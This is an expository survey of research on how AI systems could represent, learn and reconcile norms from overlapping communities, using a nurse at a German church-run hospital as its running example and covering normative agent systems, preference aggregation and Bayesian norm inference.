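# Representing and adapting to norms that differ across the communities an AI system serves

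## Norms, communities and why one AI system faces several sets of rules

A norm is a standard, written or unwritten, that marks conduct as required, allowed or forbidden for members of a group. Most adults live under several sets of norms at once, including those of a state, an employer, perhaps a religious body, and looser groups such as a neighborhood or an online forum. An AI system open to the public serves people from many of these groups, often through a single trained model. Research on this subject concerns how such a system could tell which norms apply to a request, and what it should do when those norms conflict or change.

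A nurse at a church-run hospital in Germany might ask the hospital's AI assistant, built by a US company, whether she may refuse a shift that falls on a religious holiday. She writes in English. At least four bodies have rules that bear on the answer. The German state has employment law and protections for religious belief, both partly subject to European Union law. The hospital has her contract and a roster policy, and the church that runs it has rules for the people in its service. The US developer's rules concern what the assistant may say, not what the nurse may do. She doesn't say which holiday she means, whether it belongs to the hospital's church or to another faith, or what her contract provides. The ward may also have an unwritten custom that anyone who wants a holiday off finds a colleague to swap with. A nurse who ignores it may lose her colleagues' goodwill even if the law lets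 her refuse the shift.

### What counts as a norm

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test environment where an AI agent joins a simulated group with an unstated rule, defines a norm as a public classification of behaviour as permissible or impermissible, backed by observable sanctions. A sanction is any cost that a community imposes for a breach, from silence or exclusion to a legal penalty. Under this definition, an action can be possible without being permitted. In NormGym's simulated cafés and shops, an agent can make a forbidden move and is sanctioned afterwards. *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues, 2013) treats the possibility of violation as basic to norms. A station gate that opens only to a valid ticket more or less replaces the rule against travelling without one, though a determined passenger can still break the gate. Duties to act,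 such as a nurse's duty to turn up for work, are harder to build into the surroundings.

A community here is a group that shares norms and responds to breaches of them. Its normative system consists of those norms and the ways the community interprets, enforces and changes them. The hospital's normative system, for example, includes the roster policy, which is a single norm, as well as the manager who decides what the policy means in unusual cases, the written warning for breaching it, and the procedure for amending it.

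Computer scientists who build systems of interacting software agents use "institution" more narrowly than in everyday speech, to mean a formal set of rules that define what events count as, who has power to do what, and what is permitted or obligatory. Kampik, Mansour and colleagues (2022), in *Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web*, add that people create and evaluate an institution's norms as a coherent set. Someone can have the power to do something without having permission to do it. Andrighetto and colleagues give the example of a priest whose church forbids him to marry a mixed-faith couple unless they promise to raise their children in the faith. If he marries them without the promise, he has broken a rule and may face a penalty, but the couple are still married. Similarly, a ward manager might approve a shift swap without permission to do so, and the swap could still be valid.

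The nurse's wish to have the day free is a personal preference. *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2014) describes social norms as evaluations that any representative member of a community is expected to share, whatever that member privately thinks. A value, such as respect for conscience, is more general than a preference or a norm. It can motivate norms without fixing their content. For example, one hospital might honour conscience by excusing believers from work on their holidays, and another by letting every employee pick two days off a year. Some norms have no evident value behind them. Researchers call these "silly rules", and the usual examples are dress codes and greeting rituals. Communities may enforce silly rules as seriously as rules that prevent harm.

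A mere regularity is a pattern in what people do that nobody enforces. The nurses on a ward may all drink coffee at ten out of habit, but the practice is a norm only if they criticize a nurse who doesn't. An outsider will find it hard to tell the two apart while everyone conforms, and *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) reports that language-model agents copied a group's incidental quirks along with the rule it actually enforced. Permissions are easy to overlook for a similar reason. On the paper's account, letting people read whatever books they choose is as much a norm as banning blasphemous ones, but an observer can detect it only from the absence of punishment.

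### Classification and punishment by third parties

Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Weingast, a political scientist, built a small model to explain why a group would hold to a shared standard when its members disagree about what is right and punishing others leaves the punisher worse off. The model doesn't assume a police force or a natural preference for fairness.

Two buyers deal repeatedly with one seller. In any period, the seller may take a shortcut that profits the seller and may harm a buyer. Each buyer has a view of which shortcuts breach the contract, but neither the seller nor the other buyer can see it. A buyer can punish the seller only by not buying for a period, and the seller is deterred only if both buyers do this together. So each buyer needs the other to help punish wrongs that the other did not suffer, and both need to know which acts call for punishment.

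Two buyers who can deter a seller only by boycotting together need a shared way to tell which conduct is punishable. Hadfield and Weingast call this a classification institution, and it can be anything from shared custom to a court. It needs no power to enforce anything. If both buyers consult it, and each knows that the other does, they can boycott on the same occasions. Each will accept the loss from a boycott only if the public classification matches her private judgement often enough to make the resulting order better for her than having none. If either buyer finds the match too poor, the boycott fails and the seller is not deterred. Hadfield and Weingast derive from this condition several features that legal philosophers usually defend on moral grounds, including publicity, clarity, stability, generality and neutral reasoning. However, the classification needs to serve only those members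 whose help in punishing is essential, so a stable order can neglect everyone else.

An essay on AI and democracy from the Knight First Amendment Institute applies the account to AI agents and counts mockery, criticism, exclusion from cooperation and ostracism as punishment, along with fines and force. In a normative order, third parties punish according to the group's classification. The ward has such an order if colleagues who lost nothing stop swapping shifts with the nurse because she broke the ward's rule. It is retaliation if the colleague who lost her weekend snaps at the nurse out of personal grievance. The ward's classification institution may be wholly implicit, and an outsider can then find it only by watching what people avoid and punish, or by asking them.

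The account explains well why a written rule can have no force while an unwritten one does. It explains norms that create powers less well. A label of "punishable" or "not punishable" does not capture that the priest's marriage is valid even though it is forbidden, and an assistant that advises on leave, contracts or approvals will often need facts of this kind.

It also takes the group's membership as given. Hadfield and Weingast say a theory of normative order must explain how far the relevant community extends for a given behaviour, where its evaluations come from, and how they influence individual choices. Their framework concentrates on the source of evaluations, but for the nurse's assistant the first question is how far the community extends.

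In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay's account, each person belongs to many groups, including households, workplaces, religious bodies, online communities and nations, and each group can have its own classification institution. Other institutions set each group's domain. The essay's example is the US constitution, which lets religious groups shun a member for immodest dress but not abuse children or break federal anti-discrimination law.

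Germany has an arrangement of this kind, and it resembles the nurse's case. Article 140 of the Basic Law, the German constitution, gives religious communities wide autonomy in their own affairs, including employment, as ICLRS's *The EUCJ Ruling in Katholische Schwangerschaftsberatung v. JB* (2026) explains. Courts decide the limits of that autonomy. On 17 March 2026 the European Court of Justice ruled that a Catholic association may not dismiss an employee solely for leaving the Church while it employs non-Catholics in the same job. Verfassungsblog's *Towards a Tiered System of Duties of Loyalty in Church Employment Law* (2026) interprets the judgment as separating loyalty to the Church from loyalty to the religious employer. National courts must now assess, case by case, whether an employee's departure from the Church poses a probable and substantial risk to the employer's mission.

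That ruling concerns church membership and does not settle whether the nurse may stay at home on a holiday. It does complicate the idea that one higher institution assigns each group its domain, because the German Federal Constitutional Court also rules on the same boundary. Verfassungsblog's *Egenberger* (2025) recounts how, in the case of that name, the German court applied EU standards and German fundamental rights together and so avoided a clash with the European court. An assistant that consulted only one court's rulings could get the boundary wrong.

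### Two research traditions

Normative multi-agent systems are systems of software agents governed by explicit norms that the agents can follow, break or revise. Research on these systems describes norms precisely enough for a program to use, specifying to whom a norm applies, under what conditions, from what date and with what effect. Kampik and colleagues describe three kinds of agent. Norm-unaware agents comply because of outside controls. Norm-aware agents weigh their goals against the penalty for breaking a norm and the chance of enforcement. Value-aware agents can also help make and revise norms. In the paper's running example, a patient registered with a clinic in one state wants a vaccination near his home in another, so the software handling his request has to deal with the policies of two health systems. This research handles unwritten norms less well. According to Kampik and colleagues,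 most of it treats a norm as having emerged once about 90% of the agents adopt it, which measures how common a behaviour is but not whether anyone would punish a departure from it.

Legal pluralism is the presence of several legal or law-like orders in one social setting, and also the name of the scholarship that studies it. Scholars in this field treat state law as one order among several, each with its own rules and ways of enforcing them, but they still disagree about how broadly to apply the word "law". Hadfield and Weingast side with the legal anthropologists and sociologists who refuse to equate law with government. Their examples include medieval Iceland, merchants' guilds and trade fairs, and gold-rush California before it had a state government. They also deny that a legal order must cover all of life or be supreme in its territory. On this view, an assistant that consulted only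 the German statute would miss the church's rules and the ward's, which the nurse also lives under.

### Why averaged preferences do not settle whose norms apply

Developers commonly shape a language model's conduct by reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from these choices to give any response a score, and further training pushes the language model towards responses that score well. The standard method assumes that the probability of a random annotator preferring response *y* to response *y′* on prompt *x* is

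P(*y* ≻ *y′*) = σ( r(*x*, *y*) − r(*x*, *y′*) ),

where r is the score and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any difference in scores into a number between 0 and 1. The method treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around one true answer.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys what happens when annotators' disagreements are real. With unlimited comparisons and no limit on the form of the score, the reward model produces the same ranking of responses as the Borda rule, a voting method. A response's Borda score is the probability that a random annotator prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. The rule favours responses that are broadly acceptable over those that some people strongly support and others strongly oppose.

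An invented case shows how averaging annotators' preferences could affect the answer the nurse gets. The candidate answers are "yes, you may refuse", "no, you may not" and "ask your manager". Of 100 annotators, 40 live where the law backs refusal, and they rank "yes" first, "ask your manager" second and "no" last. Another 40 live where the law does not back refusal, and they rank the answers in the reverse order. The last 20 prefer "ask your manager" and split evenly on the other two. Against one of the other two answers chosen at random, "ask your manager" wins 60% of the time and each definite answer wins 45%. Averaging therefore ranks the evasive answer highest, although it is the local rule in neither place and 80 annotators put first a definite answer that was correct where they live.

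Averaging does not rule out local answers, because the reward model sees the prompt and could in principle score the same answer differently depending on the country and employer named in it. But the score does not record whose norm it reflects, and when the prompt lacks this context, the default depends on who happened to be annotating. Wynn and colleagues argue more broadly that learning from feedback, training on a written list of principles, and "pluralistic" methods that try to reflect many viewpoints all align a model with individuals or aggregates of individuals, not with the dynamics of a group. Even if every nurse preferred free holidays, that preference would not give any of them the right to one.

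A preference label also mixes judgements about what a norm permits with other reasons for preferring a response. An annotator may believe that the nurse is entitled to refuse and still prefer the response that urges her to work, because it is kinder to the patients or better written. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) criticises current practice for conflating judgements about a particular norm with preferences all things considered. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) attributes the problem to the form of the data, because a preference ordering puts A above B without representing why. Annotators for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, considered whether answers were helpful, honest and harmless, and the training then collapsed their feedback into a single reward signal, according to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026).

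Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning each AI system with standards that suit its social role, negotiated by everyone with a stake in the system. For a hospital's staff assistant, such standards are a more promising target than the average annotator. But any sensible standard for that role would require the assistant to respect the applicable law and policy, so someone or something would still have to determine which laws and policies apply to each request.

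### Five tasks

To answer the nurse well, an assistant would first have to represent each norm together with the community it belongs to, because whether "staff may refuse holiday shifts" is true depends on the hospital or state. It would have to learn unwritten norms, such as the custom about swaps, from what people do and how others react. Then it would have to identify which communities' norms apply to the request. Andrighetto and colleagues listed a version of this as an open problem in 2013, asking how to specify the contexts in which norms apply and how to ensure that agents can tell which context they are in.

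It makes sense to resolve conflicts only after working out which norms apply, since some disappear when a norm is ruled out. The remaining conflicts need a rule of priority, a compromise, or a person with the authority to decide.

The last task is to keep what the system has learned up to date. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) simulates assistants that move their estimate of a user's values a fixed fraction of the way towards the user's current values at each step. When the fraction is small, the estimate becomes outdated. An assistant's knowledge of laws and workplace rules can become outdated faster, and all at once. For example, an assistant that learned German church employment law in February 2026 would have missed the European court's ruling in March.

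## Representing norms so that each belongs to a community

To apply the sentence "staff may refuse holiday shifts" to a request, a program needs to have on record which staff and holidays it covers, when it took effect, and who issued it. Researchers who build normative multi-agent systems store each norm as a record with fixed fields. Viana, Lucena and Alencar (2021), in *Towards an Adaptive and Normative Multi-Agent System Metamodel and Language*, list seven: the addressee, the condition that activates the norm, the condition that ends it, rewards, punishments, the state of affairs the norm regulates, and its deontic type (whether it requires, permits or forbids). The list has no field for the community that issued the norm or for the dates when it was in force. A designer who writes every rule for a single society of agents can omit these fields, but the nurse's assistant needs them because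 it holds norms from a state, a church, a hospital and a ward.

Legal informatics has the missing fields. OASIS's *LegalRuleML Core Specification Version 1.0* (2021), a standard for marking up legal rules so that programs can process them, can represent a rule's jurisdiction, the authority behind it and its dates, and link the rule to the passage it came from. *Legal Knowledge Graph Foundations, Part I* (2025) also distinguishes the body that issues a law from the area where it applies. For instance, Brazil's federal union can issue a law that applies only in the Manaus Free Trade Zone.

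The table fills in these fields for an invented norm on how a nurse gets a religious holiday off, as her hospital and her ward might each hold it.

| Field | Hospital's version | Ward's version |
|---|---|---|
| Issuing community | The hospital, in its roster policy | The ward's nurses, by custom |
| Scope | All wards | One ward |
| Addressee | Any nurse on the roster | Any nurse on the ward |
| Type and act | Required: ask the manager in writing | Required: find a colleague to take the shift |
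| Activation | The nurse has a shift on a religious holiday and wants it off | The same |
| Expiry | Four weeks before the shift | The start of the shift |
| Sanction | The manager refuses the request | Colleagues stop swapping with her |
| In force | From 1 January 2026, no end date | Start unknown; last observed in November 2026 |

The expiry field records when one nurse's duty about one shift ends. The dates in force are separate, because the norm still applies to the next nurse. The ward's custom has no start date because nobody enacted it, so the schema has to accept "unknown" as a value. The nurse can follow both versions by writing to the manager and finding a colleague, but an assistant that merged them into a single rule about holiday leave would probably drop one of the two duties.

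Some recent designs for language-model agents classify norms by kind and leave out the community. In *Springdrift* (2026), a system for running such agents over long periods, each norm has a level, an operator (required, advisable or indifferent) and a mark showing whether it can be fulfilled. The 14 levels run from ethical norms at the top through legal and professional ones to aesthetic ones near the bottom, and when norms conflict, the one from the higher level takes precedence. A German statute and a US statute would both be at the legal level, and none of the three fields would show which country each came from. In the worked example, an agent refuses to send a client an unreviewed report because the authority of the agent's operator over its reports is classified as "legal", although most people would call that a workplace rule.

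### How an event changes which norms hold

The records above describe regulative norms, which require, permit or forbid actions. A community also has constitutive norms, which establish what things count as. The philosopher John Searle summed them up in a formula: within some context C, a thing A counts as a B. A printed euro note, for instance, counts as money within the European Union. In the hospital, a click on "approve" might count as granting leave if the person who clicks is the ward manager.

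Padget, Elakehal and colleagues (2016), in *InstAL*, describe a language that builds institutions out of such rules. An InstAL institution has a state, which is the set of facts that currently hold in it. Some of these facts describe the domain, such as who plays which role. Others record permissions, powers and obligations. The state changes only when something happens in the world outside, and it changes in two steps:

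1. Generation rules determine whether the observed event counts as an institutional event. If no rule matches, the institution ignores it.
2. Consequence rules determine which facts the institutional event starts and which it ends.

If *S* is the old state, *E* the set of facts that end and *B* the set that begin, the new state is

*S*′ = (*S* \ *E*) ∪ *B*.

Every fact that no rule touches carries over unchanged.

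In Padget and colleagues' tendering example, an agent's request for tenders counts as an official publication only if the agent has the role of requester. The official publication gives every agent with the role of bidder both permission and power to register a bid. An obligation in InstAL has three parts: what must happen, a deadline, and the violation that occurs if the deadline comes first. For example, a bidder must submit its bid before submissions close, or a "late submission" violation occurs.

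In InstAL, an event without permission triggers a violation, and an event without power has no effect on the institution's state. If the ward manager has the power to approve a swap but not permission, InstAL can therefore record the approval as both valid and a violation.

Permission and power are both different from the physical ability to act. *Aligning Institutional Power and Operational Ability* (Marino, Sileno and colleagues, 2026) models an owner who leaves goods with a broker to sell. The owner's instruction creates the broker's duty to sell. If the broker goes bankrupt, it loses the power to sell the goods and a creditor gains the power to seize them, but the broker still has the goods and can hand them to a buyer. If the creditor then takes the goods, the duty to sell remains on record although the broker can't fulfil it. The paper's method finds both mismatches by checking every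 state the process can reach. The same gap matters for AI agents with access to tools, because an assistant with a login to the rostering software may be able to approve swaps whether or not any hospital rule gives it that power.

### One event, two readings

Because each institution has its own counts-as rules, the same physical event can count as different institutional events. *Contextualized Institutions in Virtual Organizations* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2014) shows this with a simplified case of beef imported into the Netherlands. The European Union and a container terminal company each have an institution with a governance scope, which lists the actions, parties, places and goods it covers. The EU's scope covers all three terminals in the example, while the company's covers only its own, terminal A.

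A carrier has unloaded beef at terminal A and has waited two days for an inspection. It could now drive the beef away. The event falls within both scopes, so both institutions interpret it:

- For the EU, transporting the beef counts as passing the border. The carrier may not pass the border until the inspection is finished.
- For the terminal company, the same transport counts as leaving the terminal. The carrier must leave within two days of unloading, and pays a fine if it stays longer.

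The carrier breaks the EU's rule by driving off and the company's rule by waiting. The program finds this conflict by running the counts-as rules backwards, from each institutional event to the physical events that could have produced it, and checking for overlap. A search for rules that require and forbid the same act would miss the conflict, because one rule is about borders and the other is about terminals. When the researchers moved the scenario to terminal B, with beef from a trader that lacked a special customs certificate, the terminal company's rules no longer applied and the program found no conflict.

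The nurse's absence from her shift has the same structure. Her church might count it as observing a holy day, and the hospital might count it as missing work. An assistant that stored only the church's rule on holy days and the hospital's rule on missing work, without the counts-as rules that connect them to her staying home, would not detect that they concern the same act.

### Norms about other norms

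Communities also regulate one another's rules. EU directives set requirements for member states' legislation, and German law limits what a hospital may put in a contract. *A Framework for Institutions Governing Institutions* (King, Li and colleagues, 2015) extends InstAL to such cases with multi-tier institutions. The lowest tier governs what agents do, and each higher tier governs the norms that the tier directly below it imposes.

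In the notation, obl(*a*, *d*) means that *a* must happen before *d*, and pro(*a*, *d*) means that *a* must not happen before *d*. In an ordinary norm, *a* and *d* are events or facts in the world, while in a second-order norm at least one of them is itself a norm.

The worked case is a contract under which a provider photographs storm damage for a requester. Once the requester asks for a photograph, the provider must supply it before leaving the street. Once the requester asks where the provider is, the provider must reveal the location before leaving. The provider has a policy that any contract has to satisfy, and it forms the second tier. The policy says that the duty to supply a photograph may arise only after the provider accepts the request. It also says that no duty to reveal the location may arise while the provider is somewhere sensitive:

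pro( obl(reveal location, leave street), leave street ).

King and colleagues then run three events through both tiers. The requester asks for a photograph on street A, and the contract imposes the duty at once, although the provider has accepted nothing. The provider walks to street B, which is sensitive. The requester asks for the provider's location, and the contract imposes a duty to reveal it. The program reports two breaches of the policy, one for each duty, and separately reports that the provider broke the contract by leaving street A without supplying the photograph. It therefore distinguishes a person who breaks a rule from a rule that should not have applied to that person.

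The check can cover one sequence of events or every sequence up to a chosen length, so the provider can run it before agreeing to the contract. Another program then proposes small revisions that would make the contract comply. A finding of non-compliance does not delete the lower norm, and its designers may keep it and accept the consequences. In practice, a manager can still enforce a hospital policy that breaches EU law, and the nurse needs to know both that the policy is enforced and that it breaches the law.

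King's dissertation, *Governing Governance* (2016), applies a related method to EU law, with the Charter of Fundamental Rights at the top, the Data Retention Directive below it, and data retention regulations at the bottom. It also represents lawmaking with counts-as rules, under which a government's vote for a change can count as enacting it. The 2015 framework is harder to apply when two authorities rule on the same boundary, as the European Court of Justice and the German Federal Constitutional Court do on church employment. The framework's tiers form a single column, so the modeler has to put one court above the other or leave one out.

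### Four places to keep a norm

An AI system can represent norms as formal rules, as natural-language instructions, as documents it looks up when needed, or in a trained model's weights. The instructions may be a developer's published specification or a system prompt, which is text the deployer puts before every conversation.

| Carrier | Traceable to its community? | Checkable for conflict? | Changeable alone? |
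|---|---|---|---|
| Formal rules | Yes, if the record names the issuer | Yes, by a program, as far as the rules capture the norm | Yes |
| Specification or system prompt | Only if its author says where each rule comes from | By a careful reader or a model, without a guarantee | The text, yes; its effect on answers needs testing |
| Retrieved documents | Yes, if the index stores issuer, scope and version | Outdated versions, yes; clashes of content need a reader | Yes, by replacing or re-dating a document |
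| Model weights | No | Only by questioning the model | No |

Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, explain the difference between the top and bottom rows. A classic rule base has a "tell" operation that permanently adds or revises one statement, and its developers can trace each answer back to the statements behind it. A language model has no such operation. A fact in a user's prompt lasts only for that session, and fine-tuning (further training on new data) is expensive and changes the whole model. If a hospital changed its notice period from four weeks to six, nobody could find the old figure in the weights and edit it. However, a language model can handle a broader range of questions, since a rule base fails on any question its developers did not foresee, and experts have to write its rules by hand.

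The wording of a retrieved document often doesn't show whether it applies. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Version- and Scope-Aware Question Answering over Normative Documents*, worked with about 73,000 documents from Chinese public services, many of them nearly identical notices from different cities or years. When a document enters the collection, their system extracts its issuer, dates, version history and scope into fields. It uses these fields to exclude documents before ranking the rest by relevance. The researchers chose fields over a note in the text partly because a document's replacement arrives later, and with fields the system then has to update only the link between the old document and the new one.

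On 200 questions this system scored 97.7 out of 100, and Google's hosted file search, without any added rules on version or scope, scored 88.1. In one error, the hosted service answered, with citations, that a district of Shenzhen pays certain new doctoral graduates an allowance of 80,000 yuan, when the rule sets it at 200,000. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the fields, because the two systems also used different models and indexes. Wang and colleagues were also testing their own system. Eight of the hosted service's answers scored zero because they were empty or cited nothing, which accounts for up to 4 of the 9.6 points between the systems. Strict filters can also hide the right document if a field contains the wrong date or place, so the system excludes a document only when its confidence in the field's value is high, and relaxes the filters step by step if too little evidence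 remains.

Language models can now do much of the work of writing formal rules. In *PolicyKG*, Kaewsawee, Silpasuwanchai and Anutariya (2026) had a model translate five policy documents from the Asian Institute of Technology, a university in Thailand, first into logic and then into automatic checks on data. The documents yielded 443 rules, of which 79.2% were successfully translated into logic. The rest, mostly long sentences with many joined conditions, were converted directly into checks by a cruder method.

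The method transferred badly to another community's documents. On 200 clauses from lease contracts, its score for telling duties, permissions and prohibitions apart fell from 0.81 to 0.37 (where 1 is perfect), and its score for permissions alone was 0.04. The prompt treats "shall" as the sign of a duty, but leases grant permissions with "shall be entitled". Kaewsawee and colleagues expect a new vocabulary list for leases to fix this, but that is doubtful because their system uses the list only in its last stage, after the model has classified the sentence.

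The nurse's assistant should probably store issuer, scope and dates in strict fields, because a mistake there brings in the wrong community's norm. The norm's content can stay in the community's own words, with formal rules for the parts that are already exact, such as notice periods.

### What formal rules lose

Translating a norm into logic can drop part of it without anyone noticing. In one of PolicyKG's illustrations, the original rule is that students must pay tuition fees before each semester. The logical version requires only that every student pay fees, and the final check tests for at least one payment, so a student who paid only once, and late, would pass.

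Exceptions are manageable when the community has stated them. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) gives the usual logical treatment. A norm O(*p*), "*p* is obligatory", is defeated when another norm P(¬*p* | *q*) permits not doing *p* in circumstances *q*, and *q* follows from the known facts. For example, a nurse must work her rostered shift unless she has approved leave. Exceptions that depend on someone's discretion are harder to represent this way. Kaewsawee and colleagues discuss a rule that lets a university registrar waive a course prerequisite "in cases of documented hardship". No formula specifies in advance which hardships the registrar will accept. PolicyKG records that one rule overrides another, as it did 12 times for the university's policies, but leaves a later program to work out when the override applies.

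Writing norms as formal rules doesn't remove the vagueness of terms such as "hardship". eFLINT is a language for writing norms as executable code. *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language eFLINT* (van Binsbergen, Esterhuyse and Müller, 2025) distinguishes three steps. Interpretation turns a text into rules, qualification decides which legal category the facts fall under, and assessment applies the rules to the facts. Only assessment is mechanical, while the other two steps are subjective and people go to court over them. Formal rules therefore move the judgement to an earlier point, where the user of the finished system can't see it. The people whose norm it is may also have trouble checking the result, since van Binsbergen and colleagues designed eFLINT for software experts and consider it unsuitable for legal experts.

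Members of a community can also disagree about what their own norm means. Suppose the hospital's management takes "religious holiday" to mean the Christian holidays in the state's calendar, while the staff council takes it to include the holidays of any faith. A programmer who writes down the first meaning has settled the dispute in management's favour, perhaps without knowing about it. The LegalRuleML standard from OASIS lets one rule have several rival interpretations, each marked with its origin and the jurisdiction where it applies. An assistant that used this feature could tell the nurse that management and the staff council disagree about her holiday, but it would still need to be told whose interpretation prevails before it could say whether she may stay at home.

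## Learning unwritten norms from behaviour and sanctions

A new nurse learns a ward's unwritten custom about holiday swaps by watching what the others do and how they react when somebody ignores it. Researchers call this ability normative competence: detecting sanctions, working out which behaviour caused them, and adjusting. Attempts to give software the same ability take two main forms. Some researchers write programs that assign a probability to each possible norm and revise it with every observation. Others put a language model into an unfamiliar group and test whether it can discover the group's rules.

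### Bayesian norm learning

Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, simulate a small community that lives on apples, which grow back more slowly as a nearby river gets dirtier. Experienced agents follow norms that keep the orchard productive. For example, an agent in the role of cleaner has to clean the river within 20 steps of finding it more than 30% dirty, and no agent may step onto a patch of apples in someone else's territory. A newcomer can see every action, but nobody tells it the norms. It learns them in four steps:

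1. It starts from a list of candidate norms. Oldenburg and Tan generated 68 by combining conditions and numerical thresholds, so some candidates differ only in how dirty the river must be.
2. It gives each candidate a prior, which is the probability that the norm holds before any evidence comes in. The newcomer's priors are low.
3. For each act it sees, it calculates the likelihood, which is the probability of that act if the candidate norm holds. To do so, it works out how an agent that wants apples and obeys the norm would plan. Acts that serve such a plan well are probable, and acts that break the norm are improbable.
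4. It updates its belief in the candidate, and the result becomes the prior for the next act.

For one candidate norm *N* and one observed act *a*, the update is Bayes' rule:

P(*N* | *a*) = P(*a* | *N*) P(*N*) / [ P(*a* | *N*) P(*N*) + P(*a* | not *N*) P(not *N*) ].

An act is strong evidence of a norm when the agent gives something up by doing it. If an agent wants apples but walks around a neighbour's ripe ones, a norm against taking them would explain why.

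The newcomer also assumes that everyone else already knows the norms for certain and that the same norms apply to all of them. Oldenburg and Tan accept that the others may be unsure too, but the assumption lets the newcomer combine evidence from all of them without estimating what each one believes about the norms. To simplify further, the newcomer updates its belief in each candidate norm as if that norm were the only one in force, because 68 candidates can combine in about 300 billion billion ways.

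### A worked example with two wards

Suppose an assistant has to infer whether nurses on two wards, A and B, must find a replacement before taking a holiday. It starts with a probability of 0.2 that the norm exists. If the norm exists, each nurse complies with probability 0.95. If it doesn't, half of them find a replacement anyway.

The arithmetic is easier with odds, the probability that the norm exists divided by the probability that it doesn't. The prior odds are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Each compliant act multiplies them by 0.95/0.5 = 1.9, and each non-compliant act multiplies them by 0.05/0.5 = 0.1.

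| Evidence | Compliant acts | Non-compliant acts | Odds | Probability of the norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Ward A | 5 | 0 | 6.19 | 0.86 |
| Ward B | 2 | 3 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 |
| Both wards pooled | 7 | 3 | 0.022 | 0.02 |

If the assistant treats the wards separately, it is fairly confident that ward A has the norm and almost certain that ward B doesn't. If it pools the ten acts, it concludes that there is no such norm and gives every nurse on ward A the wrong advice. One non-compliant act cancels about three and a half compliant ones, so a few people from another community can hide a norm that everyone in the first one follows. The only error in the calculation is the assumption that all ten nurses share one set of norms, which is also what makes Oldenburg and Tan's newcomer learn quickly.

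Recording which community each observation came from fixes this, although it leaves less evidence about each community. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* describes a related scheme by Sarathy and colleagues, which ties each norm to a context and records how uncertain that norm is. The calculation above also gives an act from years ago the same weight as one from last week.

The result depends heavily on what nurses would do without a norm. If 90% of them would find a replacement anyway out of courtesy, the five compliant acts on ward A raise the probability of a norm only from 0.20 to 0.25. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) argues that some research on groups of language-model agents has the same weakness, and calls for measuring shared expectations as well as behaviour.

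### Results with Bayesian learners

In Oldenburg and Tan's first experiment, a newcomer watched three experienced agents follow five norms. It learned most of them within 300 steps, whereas earlier systems that adjusted their habits without reasoning about rules needed millions. It did badly on a farmer's duty to pay the cleaner in apples. The farmer had to chase the cleaner around the orchard to pay, and the newcomer tended to conclude that there was no such duty. By the end, it gave the duty an average probability of 0.4.

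The newcomer also accepted many norms that nobody held. By the end it had found 83% of the five real norms, but only 32% of the norms it accepted were real. When the experienced agents followed just one norm, only 6% were. Some false norms arose because the newcomer never saw certain situations. The cleaner kept the river fairly clean, so the newcomer never saw anyone move while the river was more than 55% dirty, and it inferred that moving then was forbidden. Other false norms were near-duplicates of real ones with a different threshold. An assistant with this fault would tell nurses not to do things that nobody on the ward objects to.

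Following the five norms raised the group's total reward and kept more of its fields productive. To test whether norms outlast the agents who hold them, Oldenburg and Tan then gave six agents limited lifespans and replaced each one that died with a novice. A ban on overpicking apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but duties tied to a role often died out even with lifespans of 600. A novice could learn the ban from all five of the other agents, but the duties of its role from only one. Splitting evidence by community likewise leaves a learner with fewer people to learn each norm from. The duties probably also died out because every 10 steps the agents redrew the set of norms they would follow, abandoning half-finished duties.

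None of these experiments included sanctions. Oldenburg and Tan built their agents to dislike breaking any norm they believed in.

### What a sanction adds

People infer norms from sanctions as well as from conduct. Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, asked 200 people in the US to judge short illustrated stories. In one, a diner leaves a tray on the table and a stranger then asks the diner to return it. Participants thought a tray-return norm was less likely after the diner left the tray, and more likely again after the stranger spoke up. A story about littering produced the same pattern. Three models that explain conduct by both norms and personal desires had correlations with these judgements between 0.83 and 0.98, compared with only 0.38 and 0.46 for a model without desires. People apparently consider that someone might return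 a tray out of personal preference rather than because of a norm.

Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues built a program that learns norms from compliance, violations and sanctions together (*A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification*, 2016). Earlier methods relied on one kind of evidence. Some required visible sanctions, so they learned little in groups that mostly complied. Oren and Meneguzzi's method, first presented in 2013 and described in *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (2020), does not use sanctions. It looks for states that agents always reach or always avoid, and its basic form requires everyone to comply.

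Cranefield and colleagues tested their program on agents travelling through a network of 35 points, under norms about which points they had to visit or avoid. For each candidate norm, the program calculates the odds that the norm holds versus there being no norms at all. After 20 observations of agents that violated the norms 1% of the time, 65% of the program's plans complied with the real norms, compared with 45% for a method based on sanctions and none for Oren and Meneguzzi's method. More than a third of the program's plans therefore broke a norm. When the observed agents made no effort to comply, 57% of its plans complied. The test used norms written in the program's own format.

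Their model can extend the worked example. Suppose a sixth nurse on ward A takes a holiday without finding a replacement. Her conduct alone lowers the probability of the norm from 0.86 to 0.38. Cranefield and colleagues' experiments assume that agents notice 99% of violations and sanction 99% of those they notice, while punishment for unrelated reasons follows 1% of steps. On those figures, seeing her sanctioned multiplies the odds of the norm by 98 and raises its probability to 0.98.

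Real sanctions are rarely so clear. Wynn and colleagues point out that silence, exclusion and the removal of a post from an online forum often come without an explanation. If the nurse's colleagues react to half of all breaches, and go quiet for unrelated reasons one time in ten, their silence multiplies the odds by only 5.5, and the probability rises to 0.77.

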